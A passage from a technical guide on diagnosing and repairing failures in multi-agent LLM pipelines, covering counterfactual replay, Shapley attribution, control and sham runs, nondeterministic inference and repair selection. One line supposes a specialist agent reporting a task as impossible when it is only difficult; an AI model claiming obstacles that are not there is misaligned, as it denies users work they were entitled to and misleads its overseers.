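Zhang's experiments on household tasks, which compared the recorded action with four alternatives at each of 172 points, had an even lower yield. Each action was run 16 times in the main evaluation, and only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. The agent used a small model, and averaging over the four alternatives could have hidden a single good one among bad ones. Still, a developer who applies Shah's rule to a real run may find that no step qualifies.

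### When failure requires two faults

In another of Shah's synthetic tests, the process fails only if two steps both go wrong. Judging by the figures, each step goes wrong 30% of the time, so a completely new run fails 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The recorded run failed, so the total effect to explain is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and has an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second leaves a 30% chance of failure, for an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, much more than the total. The rule of choosing the latest step with a clear effect would select only the second step, although the two contributed equally.

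Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the different combinations of recorded and redrawn steps. Keeping one faulty step raises the risk of failure from 9% to 30% if the other is redrawn, and from 30% to 100% if the other is kept. These increases average 45.5 percentage points, so each faulty step has a Shapley value of 0.455. Shah's simulation gave 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and approximately zero for a third, irrelevant step.

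The calculation is harder to apply to a plan and its execution, because the execution depends on the plan. To find the chart generator's share, we have to generate a new plan while keeping the chart generator's step as recorded. But the recorded chart shows 2005 to 2015 whatever the new plan says. In the example where the chart generator corrects half of the wrong plans, keeping the recorded chart gives the plan a share of 0.175 and the chart generator 0.675. If we instead keep only the chart generator's failure to correct wrong years, the shares are 0.525 and 0.325. Which component gets the larger share therefore depends on what "keeping a step" means.

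Shah validated the method only on synthetic processes with known causes. These tests show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold, but they don't show how accurately the method would divide responsibility between a real orchestrator and its specialists.

### Redrawing a decision or correcting it

Redrawing a decision tests whether the same model could have done better with the same information. Inserting a correct decision, as *AgenTracer* does to find the decisive error, tests whether a better decision would have helped. The two tests can give different results for the same step.

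*ReplayRCA*, which tests diagnoses in a simulated online retailer, describes an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Inserting the right amount at step 40 repairs the run. Sampling that step again probably wouldn't, because the agent still hasn't read the policy and can only guess the amount. Step 40 is therefore a good place to repair the run, even though the original mistake was at step 5.

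One of the benchmark's recorded failures also had more than one possible repair. The agent's email to a customer had failed the final check. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the run replaced the email at step 43, and at least four of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five that repeated the agent's own email. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none without the change. A successful correction at one step would not rule out a successful correction at the other.

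For a suspected planning fault, a developer can learn more by using both methods:

| Redrawn plans | Correct plan inserted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often succeed | Succeeds | The orchestrator can plan the task but made a mistake this time |
| Rarely succeed | Succeeds | The orchestrator lacks the ability or the information to plan the task |
| Rarely succeed | Fails | There is a fault elsewhere, possibly in addition to one in the plan |

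Gonuguntla's image-generation study contains examples of the first two cases. On new attempts, the same model replaced about two thirds of the bad plans with valid ones. For the rest, the correct plan had to come from another source.

In the second case, a further replay can help show whether the orchestrator lacked ability or information. The developer restores the run, gives the orchestrator the missing information without telling it what to do, and has it plan again several times. If most of the new plans are right, the orchestrator was able to plan the task. Whether the original error counts as a planning fault then depends on whether the orchestrator could have obtained the information itself, for example by reading a policy it had skipped.

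## Randomness, imperfect replay and control runs

When a replay with the right years produces a good electricity report, the correction may have made no difference, because the unchanged run might also have succeeded on a second try. To find out, a developer needs control runs, which restart from the same step with nothing changed.

### Lucky repairs

If an unchanged run succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A developer who tries five useless edits on each failed run will therefore appear to fix about two thirds of the failures.

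Any score that treats one success in several attempts as enough has this problem, including CausalFlow's responsibility score and pass@k, the share of tasks with at least one success in k attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) calls pass@k an optimistic bound and suggests also considering a pessimistic one, the share of tasks that succeed in all k attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and k = 5, the optimistic figure is 67% and the pessimistic one is 0.03%.

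The share of failures that a retry fixes by chance varies greatly between systems. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a method that diagnoses and repairs failed runs. The method repaired 85 of 123 failures, but retrying alone repaired 53, so the diagnosis accounts for about 32. In the experiments by Luan and colleagues, three fresh attempts repaired only 6.9% of failures. No single correction for chance would fit both systems, so each experiment needs its own control.

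A re-run can also produce a correct answer without fixing the fault. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The system never obtained the weather records it needed. In an unguided re-run, it answered 30%, which counted as correct on the benchmark, with a note that the answer relied on general historical patterns.

Runs can also succeed by luck. Luan and colleagues re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A developer who re-runs only failures can't see this, because a failed run can only stay the same or improve. Re-running some earlier successes, with and without the change, would show whether the change does harm.

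### Controls at the same step

*ReplayRCA* pairs every changed run with a "placebo" that keeps the agent's original action at the chosen step. The agent then continues by itself, five times with the change and five times without. The score is the difference between the two success rates. In a check that changed nothing at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, and subtracting the placebo's success rate left −0.6 percentage points, close to the expected zero.

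The control has to start at the same step as the change because the chance of recovery depends on where the run restarts. In the run with the faulty email at step 43, repeating that email led to success in one of five attempts. Repeating the refund at step 42 led to success in three of five, since the agent then wrote a new email. When one diagnosing model changed the amount of that refund, all five continuations failed, so the edit lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points compared with the step 42 control.

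Repeated failures don't prove that a failure is stable either. In a pilot with a stronger agent, *ReplayRCA* found three tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. Replays of those failures with the original action succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

Luan and colleagues used a different control, in which some runs got a single intervention at a random step or at the last step, without any evidence about the error. Random-step interventions repaired 3.7% of failures and last-step interventions repaired 1.3%, compared with 20.15% for interventions at a suspicious step. Intervening alone therefore doesn't explain the repairs. But the interventions at suspicious steps also included advice based on the symptoms, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the location from that of the advice.

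### How many re-runs are enough?

Three successes in five runs give an observed success rate of 60%, but the true rate could be very different. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in five runs, the interval is about 23% to 88%. For thirty successes in fifty runs, it is about 46% to 72%, so ten times as many runs make the interval only about two and a half times narrower.

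In a comparison with a control, both success rates are uncertain. On the email task, most of the corrections succeeded in all five runs, while the control succeeded in one of five. If a correction had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Two other corrections succeeded in four of five runs, for which the probability is about 21%. Five runs of each kind can provide good evidence only for very large effects.

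The number of runs should depend on the size of the effect the developer wants to detect. With independent runs, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, detecting a rise from 20% to 60% requires about 23 runs with the change and 23 without. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% requires about 290 of each.

Benchmark scores also vary, even though they average over many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on software repair tasks, using three models and two agent systems. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run used. The researchers warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

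However often a developer re-runs the electricity report, the results provide no evidence about how often wrong years cause other reports to fail.

### Paired runs

A developer can pair replays as Gonuguntla paired pictures, by starting both runs from the same saved state with the same random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. If a tool happens to fail in the unchanged run, it then tends to fail in the changed one too, so the difference between the runs depends less on luck. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses this approach to compare an agent's action with an alternative, starting both from the same snapshot.

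If A is the outcome with the change and B the outcome without it, each scored 1 or 0, the variance of their difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Suppose 60% of runs succeed with the change and 50% without it. If the runs are independent, the covariance is zero and the variance is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. If, with pairing, every run that succeeds without the change also succeeds with it, the variance falls to 0.09. The developer then needs less than a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. Pairing usually helps less in practice, because once the two runs take different actions, the same random draws no longer affect the same events.

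The statistical test should use the pairing too. For pass/fail results, McNemar's test ignores pairs in which both runs had the same outcome and checks whether the remaining pairs favor one condition. Suppose a developer reruns 50 failures, each once with the change and once without it. Ten succeed only with the change, two succeed only without it, and the other 38 have the same outcome in both runs. If the change made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time.

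### Why identical requests can give different answers

Developers often try to remove randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always outputs the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Luan and colleagues did this, but their runs still varied.

One reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. As *Vosti* (2026) explains, the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the size and shape of the data. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that may differ. *CoRun* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the prompt, settings and seed are the same.

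Software that gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch already exists, but it has been slow. *CoRun* reports that such software can reduce a server's throughput by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required repeatable results forced the whole batch onto the slower software and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why repeatable inference is used mostly for debugging and verification.

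The slowdown from repeatable serving is shrinking quickly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. But developers can use it only on servers whose software they control.

Users of a hosted model usually can't choose which requests share a batch or confirm that the provider uses their seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four comparable calls gave the same answer, whereas all 34 calls did on a server they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have discarded the seed, but the result shows why developers have to measure repeatability on the service they use.

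### When a restored run differs from the original

A saved state can seem complete but lack something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored them and compared what followed with the original continuation. Each restored snapshot matched the saved one exactly, and the restored process used the same seed. Yet the restored run diverged from the original for nine of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and for 20 when 20% failed.

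The snapshot did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Suppose a seed produces the sequence fail, work, work, work, work, fail, and the system saves its state after three calls. In the live run, the next three results are work, work, fail. A restored run that restarts the sequence gets fail, work, work instead. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, every restored run matched the live one.

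They also restored each state five times and compared the copies. The copies agreed in all 24 states because they all restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. A developer therefore has to compare restored runs with a separate reference, such as the live run or a run rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps, rather than only with each other.

The experiment used a fixed program rather than a language model to choose the actions, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's behavior. The problem also never changed the final grades, because the program retried failed calls until they worked, so a check of those grades would have missed it.

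*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* shows how much the result of such a check depends on what it compares. The researchers twice replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps such as phone and music services. One replay used reconstructed settings, and the other also reset the random-number generator before every interaction.

| What had to match the original | Reconstructed settings | With resets |
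|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most failures under the strictest check came from differences in the text about when login tokens expired, which did not affect the databases. But in four cases, the phone records differed even though the text and the verdict matched.

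Even a replay that passes the strictest check can behave differently later. In one run with 20 logins, both versions passed, but the version with resets produced the same login token every time, while the other produced 20 different ones. After a logout, creating a playlist with the first token worked in the version with different tokens but failed in the version with resets, because the logout had cancelled its only token.

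External services can also respond differently during a replay. Luan and colleagues reproduced the recorded steps before each failure exactly, then let the system continue without a repair. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% after a complete restart. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one with a "too many requests" error.

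More re-runs don't solve this kind of problem. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay to train software agents, deliberately added random errors to the replayed steps to test their effect. Averaging two replays instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the agents' success rate. But according to the paper, averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift. If every restored run lacks the same file, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of how the pipeline behaves without that file, not of how it behaves with it.

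### Exact and statistical agreement

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that any study based on replay report a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored and live runs when nothing has been changed. They also propose that researchers decide in advance what rate is good enough. They reviewed earlier work, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay, and found no study that reported this rate.

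The kind of agreement depends on the claim:

- Exact agreement means that the restored run repeats the live run step by step when the random draws are the same. A developer needs this to claim that correcting the years would have saved that particular report, with every other chance event unchanged.
- Statistical agreement means that restored and live runs have nearly the same success rate or other chosen measure, although individual runs differ. This is enough to claim that correcting the years raises the chance of a good report.

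A hosted model may allow only the second kind, because its answers can vary for reasons the user can't control. That is usually enough for deciding what to repair, since the repaired system will face new random events anyway. But it requires repeated runs, and the original failure can't be the only basis for comparison because the developer chose it for having failed. A fair test would save the state partway through a sample of new runs, let those runs continue, and restore copies of the saved states.

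As with the planners in Ekne's Risk games, failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none, so the developer has to show that any difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. This can require a large sample. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that equivalence tests with a margin of five percentage points could need about 1,500 effective pairs in an experiment they have designed but not run.

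### Real plans and sham plans

An unchanged control run does not account for the effects of an added plan's extra length or of giving the agent text labeled as a plan. A sham plan can control for both because it has the length and the label without the useful content.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer. Some runs received a plan written in advance for the task. Others received shuffled words from the retailer's policy, with the same word count and label as the plan. Matching the runs by model, task and attempt number gave 265 pairs from four models and 23 tasks.

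Real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, because runs on the same task tend to have similar results and the 265 pairs are therefore not independent. By a rough calculation, the lower limit of a 95% interval would be about zero. The result also depends on the choice of models, since the 90% interval includes zero when the analysis leaves out either DeepSeek Flash or Qwen.

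The sham plan controls for the number of words and the label, but not for readability or structure. A real plan might help partly because it is an orderly list, even if some of its steps are wrong. A clear, well-organized plan for a different task would be a stricter control. The shuffled words might also have confused the agents and made the real plans look better. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. Runs with a sham plan succeeded 1.89 points more often than runs with no plan, although the interval, from −3.45 to 7.09, does not rule out some harm.

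People wrote the real plans by hand, and there is no record of what information they had. Part of the gain may therefore come from facts the agents could not have known, as with the tests in *ORACLE-SWE*.

For a small correction, such as changing the years in the electricity plan, a suitable sham would reword the same sentence but keep the wrong years. If both versions produce good reports equally often, any improvement did not come from correcting the years.

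### Repeating the same planner

Comparisons between models also need control runs. *LazyAgent* (Heng, 2026) tested a system that carries out only the plan steps the user's request needs, and measured how many tokens this saved with three planning models. The study counted a task only if the planner's code ran successfully. The planners failed on different tasks, which looked like a difference in ability.

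Heng then ran one of the planners, GPT-5.6-terra, a second time with the same settings and a temperature of zero. Each round succeeded on 28 tasks, but only 25 tasks succeeded in both. Three succeeded only in the first round and three only in the second. These six included two of the three tasks that had seemed to separate the planners.

The average saving was more stable. It moved by at most about 2.3 points between the two rounds, compared with 4.6 points between two planners on the same goals and seven to eight points across all three. Some of the difference between planners is therefore probably real. Results for individual goals were much less reliable. Between rounds, 31% of them moved by more than five points, and one moved by 47.5. Heng repeated only one planner, and only once, so these figures are only a rough guide to the noise.

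### A checklist for re-runs

1. Before running anything, write down the suspected fault, the step to change, what will count as success and how many runs to make.
2. Save files, databases, login tokens and the positions of random-number generators along with the messages.
3. Restore some runs without changes, compare them with a separate reference run, and report how often they agree and on what.
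4. Start the control runs from the same step as the changed runs, with the same number of attempts and, where possible, the same seeds.
5. If the change adds or rewrites text, include a sham version without the correction.
6. Test the change on several failures and some earlier successes, and report every attempt with an interval for the difference.

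## From attribution to repair in working systems

Suppose a developer has traced 100 failed electricity reports and found 50 planning faults, 35 execution faults and 15 handoff faults. The developer has time for only one repair, either a better planning prompt or a better chart generator. Each would correct half of the faults it targets.

The new prompt corrects 25 plans. But the tasks that the orchestrator planned badly are also hard to carry out, and the chart generator fails on 60% of the corrected plans, so only 10 reports are saved. The new chart generator saves 17.5 reports on average, because the plans in those runs were already right. The general formula is:

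reports saved = faults × share corrected × share of corrected runs that then succeed

This gives 50 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 for planning and 35 × 0.5 × 1 = 17.5 for execution. The planning repair would have to correct 87.5% of the bad plans to match the execution repair.

The first repair changes the value of the next. If the new chart generator also correctly handles half of the 15 corrected plans that the old one would have spoiled, the planning repair fixes 17.5 reports instead of 10. The effort required matters too. Fixing ten reports with an afternoon's work on a prompt may be a better use of time than fixing 17.5 with a month of retraining.

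Counting how often each component is blamed leaves all of this out, which helps explain why the captioning system's designers misjudged which component to improve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' reports and found that measured improvements in one part of a system often do not improve the final outcome.

### When a repair to the right stage does harm

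In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a customer-service agent with four modules: a query rewriter, a planner, a router that chooses the next tool, and a response generator. They replaced each module's output in turn with a stronger model's. Replacing the router's output reduced the failure score the most, so the router was the obvious module to repair.

They then tried a realistic repair, adding five examples of past mistakes and their corrections to one module's prompt. The table shows the change in the failure score, where a positive number means worse performance.

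| Model running the agent | Examples added to the router | Examples added to the query rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

For scale, GPT-4o mini's score averaged 1.87 when its first tool choice was right and 4.69 when it was wrong. The difference between the two repairs is statistically clear for the first two models, but the rewriter's improvement over no repair is not.

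Inserting the correct tool choice lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 2.007, so the router did have room for improvement. But rewriting the router's instructions or upgrading its model made almost no difference, and the examples made the results worse. A substitution run measures the benefit of a perfect stage, but the repairs a developer can make may achieve none of that benefit.

Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. Their measure of adaptation was high for the two models that the examples harmed and zero for the third. This evidence is weak because it covers only three models and comes from the same kind of experiment as the diagnosis. A simpler possibility is that examples drawn from the worst failures led the router to choose the wrong tool on other tasks.

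### A debugging order

The methods of attribution differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones that eliminate many explanations at once.

1. **Record every intermediate output, along with the version of each model, prompt and tool.** The record should include what each specialist actually received. If failures were just as common before the latest update, the developer can rule out the update as the main cause.
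2. **Check formats and handoffs.** Ordinary software can confirm that the plan is readable, that every step has its inputs and that no data disappeared on the way. Passing these checks rules out an unreadable plan or a dropped column, but not an ambiguous instruction.
3. **Score each stage on a sample of runs.** If nearly all the plans in failed runs are right, planning is not the main problem. The sample should include some successful runs, because a fault that is equally common in those may be harmless.
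4. **Make substitution runs on the unclear cases.** If the specialist follows a correct plan and the report is still bad, the original plan was not the only obstacle.
5. **Replay the costly failures, with control runs.** The controls can rule out luck as the explanation for a successful repair. This step comes last because it takes many runs and, as DoVer's results show, most of them may still fail.

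A developer can stop as soon as one step explains most of the failures.

### Plans that never reach a specialist

The industry report *Dynamic AI Workflow Orchestration in Practice* (Elnashar, White and Schmidt, 2026) describes a system at Nexoviq AI, a consulting firm, that turns a request into a workflow that uses up to 25 components, such as code generators and test runners. In tests with simulated components, the full system executed 99.3% of its workflows and chose the right components 88% of the time, but in real deployment it executed none of its workflows.

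The models often wrote sensible workflows but surrounded them with explanatory prose. The software that read the workflows rejected them because it accepted only strict JSON, a structured text format. This was a handoff fault, and better plans would not have helped.

The system's recovery software was designed to retry a failed tool or switch to another provider, but no tool had run. The system fell back on a placeholder workflow, whose default values made the quality and component-selection scores look moderately good. Costs also fell, because almost nothing was running. Counting the workflows that reached a real component would have exposed the problem immediately.

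Elnashar and colleagues recommend forcing the model's output into a fixed structure and checking the whole workflow for missing inputs and circular dependencies before anything runs. They also recommend starting with fixed templates for routine tasks and adding flexible planning later.

The first two recommendations follow from the failure. The case for templates is weaker, because the template version also dropped from 100% in simulation to 0% in deployment. It used the same validation and execution software, so prose around the JSON probably wasn't the whole problem. The evidence also comes from one implementation, and a 100% failure rate looks more like one repeated defect than many independent failures.

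### A table of first failures

hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025), part of a guide by the machine-learning consultant Hamel Husain, recommends a table that compares the last successful stage of each run with the first stage that failed. For the 100 failed electricity reports, it might look like this:

| Last success | Plan fails first | Instruction unreadable or ambiguous | Chart fails first | Text fails first |
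|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet read | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan written | – | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction understood | – | – | 24 | 3 |
| Chart drawn | – | – | – | 8 |

A simple count would show 11 text failures. The table also shows that eight of them came straight after a good chart, so the developer should check how the text writer receives the chart. The table's accuracy depends on the checks that decide whether each stage succeeded, and the first visible failure may not be the decisive error.

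The guide also advises developers to concentrate on early stages because errors cascade. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), researchers planted one fault in the first stage of a pipeline where each later stage sees only the previous stage's output. Four models kept only 23% to 67% of their fault-free accuracy.

That is a reason to prevent early errors, but it doesn't guarantee that an early repair will save the most runs. In the example of 100 failures, the later stage still failed on most of the corrected plans.

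### Matching the repair to the fault

| What the evidence shows | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator often plans correctly on another attempt | Check each plan with software and request a new one if it fails |
| The orchestrator lacked information | Supply the information or a way to look it up |
| The orchestrator plans badly even with the information | Use a fixed template or a stronger model |
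| The specialist fails on clear, workable instructions | Retrain or replace it, or add the tool it lacks |
| The specialist misreads the instruction | Require a fixed format with separate fields for the column, years and labels |
| The specialist cannot do what the instruction asks | Let it report the problem so that the orchestrator can plan again |

Plan checks are especially attractive when execution is slow, as it was in the image-generation study.

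When a handoff loses information that no format can restore, the developer can show a later stage the original request. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) tested where this helps most, using two sets of mathematical problems and seven models. In every case, showing the original problem to the stage after the lossy handoff worked better than showing it to the stage before. With Gemma 3 12B on one set, showing the problem only to the later stage raised accuracy by 23.5 percentage points, compared with 25.0 points for showing it to every stage. Showing it only to the earlier stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

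More information doesn't always help. Bagel performed poorly when given the full prompt and reasoning. A chart generator that sees the user's request may also repair plans silently, so the developer should log every departure from the plan.

The last repair in the table matters because a specialist that has to return something may return the wrong thing, as Magentic-One's browsing agent did when it clicked an unrelated control. For the electricity report, a message that two columns match "consumption" would be enough for the orchestrator to correct its instruction. The developer should check a sample of these messages, since a specialist may also report that a task is impossible when it is only difficult.

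*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) automatically matches repairs to faults in an assistant that remembers conversations and images. The assistant's memory has four stages: writing a record, updating it, retrieving it and answering a question. By substituting correct outputs, the researchers traced 394 of 467 wrong answers to a stage, and 62% of those 394 errors began before the answering stage.

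In normal use, the system has no correct answers to substitute, so it searches backward for the facts the question needs:

- If the retrieved records contain the facts but the answer is wrong, it answers again.
- If the facts are in a record it did not retrieve, it searches again.
- If only an earlier version of a record contains them, it redoes the update that lost them.
- If no version states them correctly, it rewrites the record from the original conversation.

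The system accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in its memory. This rule would be useful in other pipelines too. For example, a diagnosing model that attributes the wrong years to the chart generator should first have to cite an instruction that contained the right years.

### Checking work before it is finished

Leni is an AI business analyst that edits spreadsheets and researches questions. The main published evidence on it is *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), written by the founder and chief executive of the company that makes Leni. Nobody has independently replicated the study.

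On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.25% by itself. Better prompts and supporting software raised the score to 89.75%, and a checking loop raised it to 91.25%. The 80.25% score came from a public leaderboard, so the first gain, of 9.5 points, is partly due to different test conditions.

The loop recalculates the finished spreadsheet, and a small separate model, the checker, compares the result with the request. If the checker finds a discrepancy, the main model tries to fix it. Of the 397 spreadsheets that went through the loop, 40 were wrong. The checker caught eight of these, and the main model fixed six. The checker flagged none of the 357 correct spreadsheets.

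By these counts, detection is the better thing to improve next. Better fixing could save at most two more tasks, or 0.5 percentage points. Better detection could save up to 32, or eight points, if the main model fixed every error the checker found. At the current fix rate of 75%, it would save 24 tasks, or six points.

Checking can also do harm. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct before checking, c the share of errors caught, r the share of caught errors fixed, f the share of correct outputs wrongly flagged, and b the share of those that the attempted fix spoils. Checking helps only if:

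(1 − p)cr > pfb

With Leni's catch and fix rates and 90% correct outputs, the left side is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.015. A checker that flagged 5% of correct outputs and led to errors in a third of those would cancel the whole gain.

When the main model checked its own spreadsheets, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the loop's value to its independent, specialized checker. That is plausible, but the comparison is based on single runs, and the small checker had also been specially trained.

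The study also describes research tasks in which each specialist reports problems as part of a structured result, with fields for the value, its source, the specialist's confidence and the type of any error. The planner revised its plan in about 38% of these tasks, mostly because a source had failed. The company estimates that dividing the work between a planner and specialists raised accuracy from about 60% to 70%, but the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the error reports.

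### Repairing only the failed part of an image workflow

*OmniHarness* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to image and video generation. The system builds workflows in ComfyUI, a program that connects image models and editing tools. The plan includes a test for each step, and a model that can interpret images inspects the intermediate results. When something fails, another model, called the "Failure Diagnoser", looks for the cause. The system then repairs the affected steps and keeps those that have already passed, retrying at most four times.

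To test the parts of this process, the researchers removed them one at a time. On 33 complex image tasks, the results were:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 30 |
| Without local repair | 27 |
| Without checks between steps | 22 |
| Without planning | 17 |

Local repair solved three more tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checks between steps made a larger difference, and local repair depends on them to identify which steps are sound and can be kept. The experiment doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributes. A stronger test would compare repairing the diagnosed step with repairing a randomly chosen one.

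Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks depend on a model's visual judgment. If that model approves a bad intermediate image, local repair will preserve the fault and change the steps around it.

### Testing runs that used to succeed

A repair can move a fault instead of removing it. If a new handoff format requires the orchestrator to name a column, the orchestrator may guess when the user's request is unclear. If it guesses wrong, the specialist receives a readable instruction to plot the wrong data, and the handoff fault has become a planning fault.

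A repair can also stop one component from correcting another's errors. Suppose the system produces 1,000 reports, of which 900 are good. The new chart generator fixes 17.5 of the 100 bad ones, but it follows plans more literally and no longer corrects wrong years in them. If this spoils 2% of the good reports, the system loses 18, slightly more than the repair fixed. Testing only the old failures would miss this loss. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure net gain, which is the number of answers fixed minus the number damaged, divided by the number tested.

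Finding small losses takes a fairly large sample. If a developer retests 50 earlier successes and none breaks, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 2% would take about 150 retests with no breakage. This test needs control runs too.

The results in *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show how much the controls matter. The researchers prepared five possible changes to a telecom customer-service agent, including edits to its instructions, policy text and troubleshooting procedure. A diagnostic method then chose which change, if any, to make for each of 114 tasks. The agent had originally failed 83 of them.

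| Method | Earlier failures recovered | Earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Run again without changes | 12.0% | About 27% (implied by the overall success rate) |
| Language model chooses the change | 35.7% | 19.4% |
| DAAF chooses the change | 62.7% | 3.2% |

Although 19.4% of the previously successful runs failed with the language model's choices, apparently even more failed when re-run unchanged, so the choices may have done no harm overall. DAAF's 3.2% is one lost run out of only 31 earlier successes.

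DAAF did better because it had learned from 5,280 training runs what each change tends to do. Those runs also showed that the changes interact. When tested alone, 11.4% of changes altered the outcome, compared with 31.0% when combined with others. For 472 of 1,100 task-change pairs, the effect was positive in one order and negative in another. Each estimate used only two orders and two repetitions, so chance may explain some of these reversals.

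On the test tasks, the recovery rate was 62.7% after DAAF's first repair. Changing the agent's instructions as well raised it to 81.5%. Changing the policy text instead gave 60.6%, a difference from the first repair that could be due to chance. Because repairs can interact in this way, a developer who makes several should re-test the whole system after each one rather than add up the gains measured separately.
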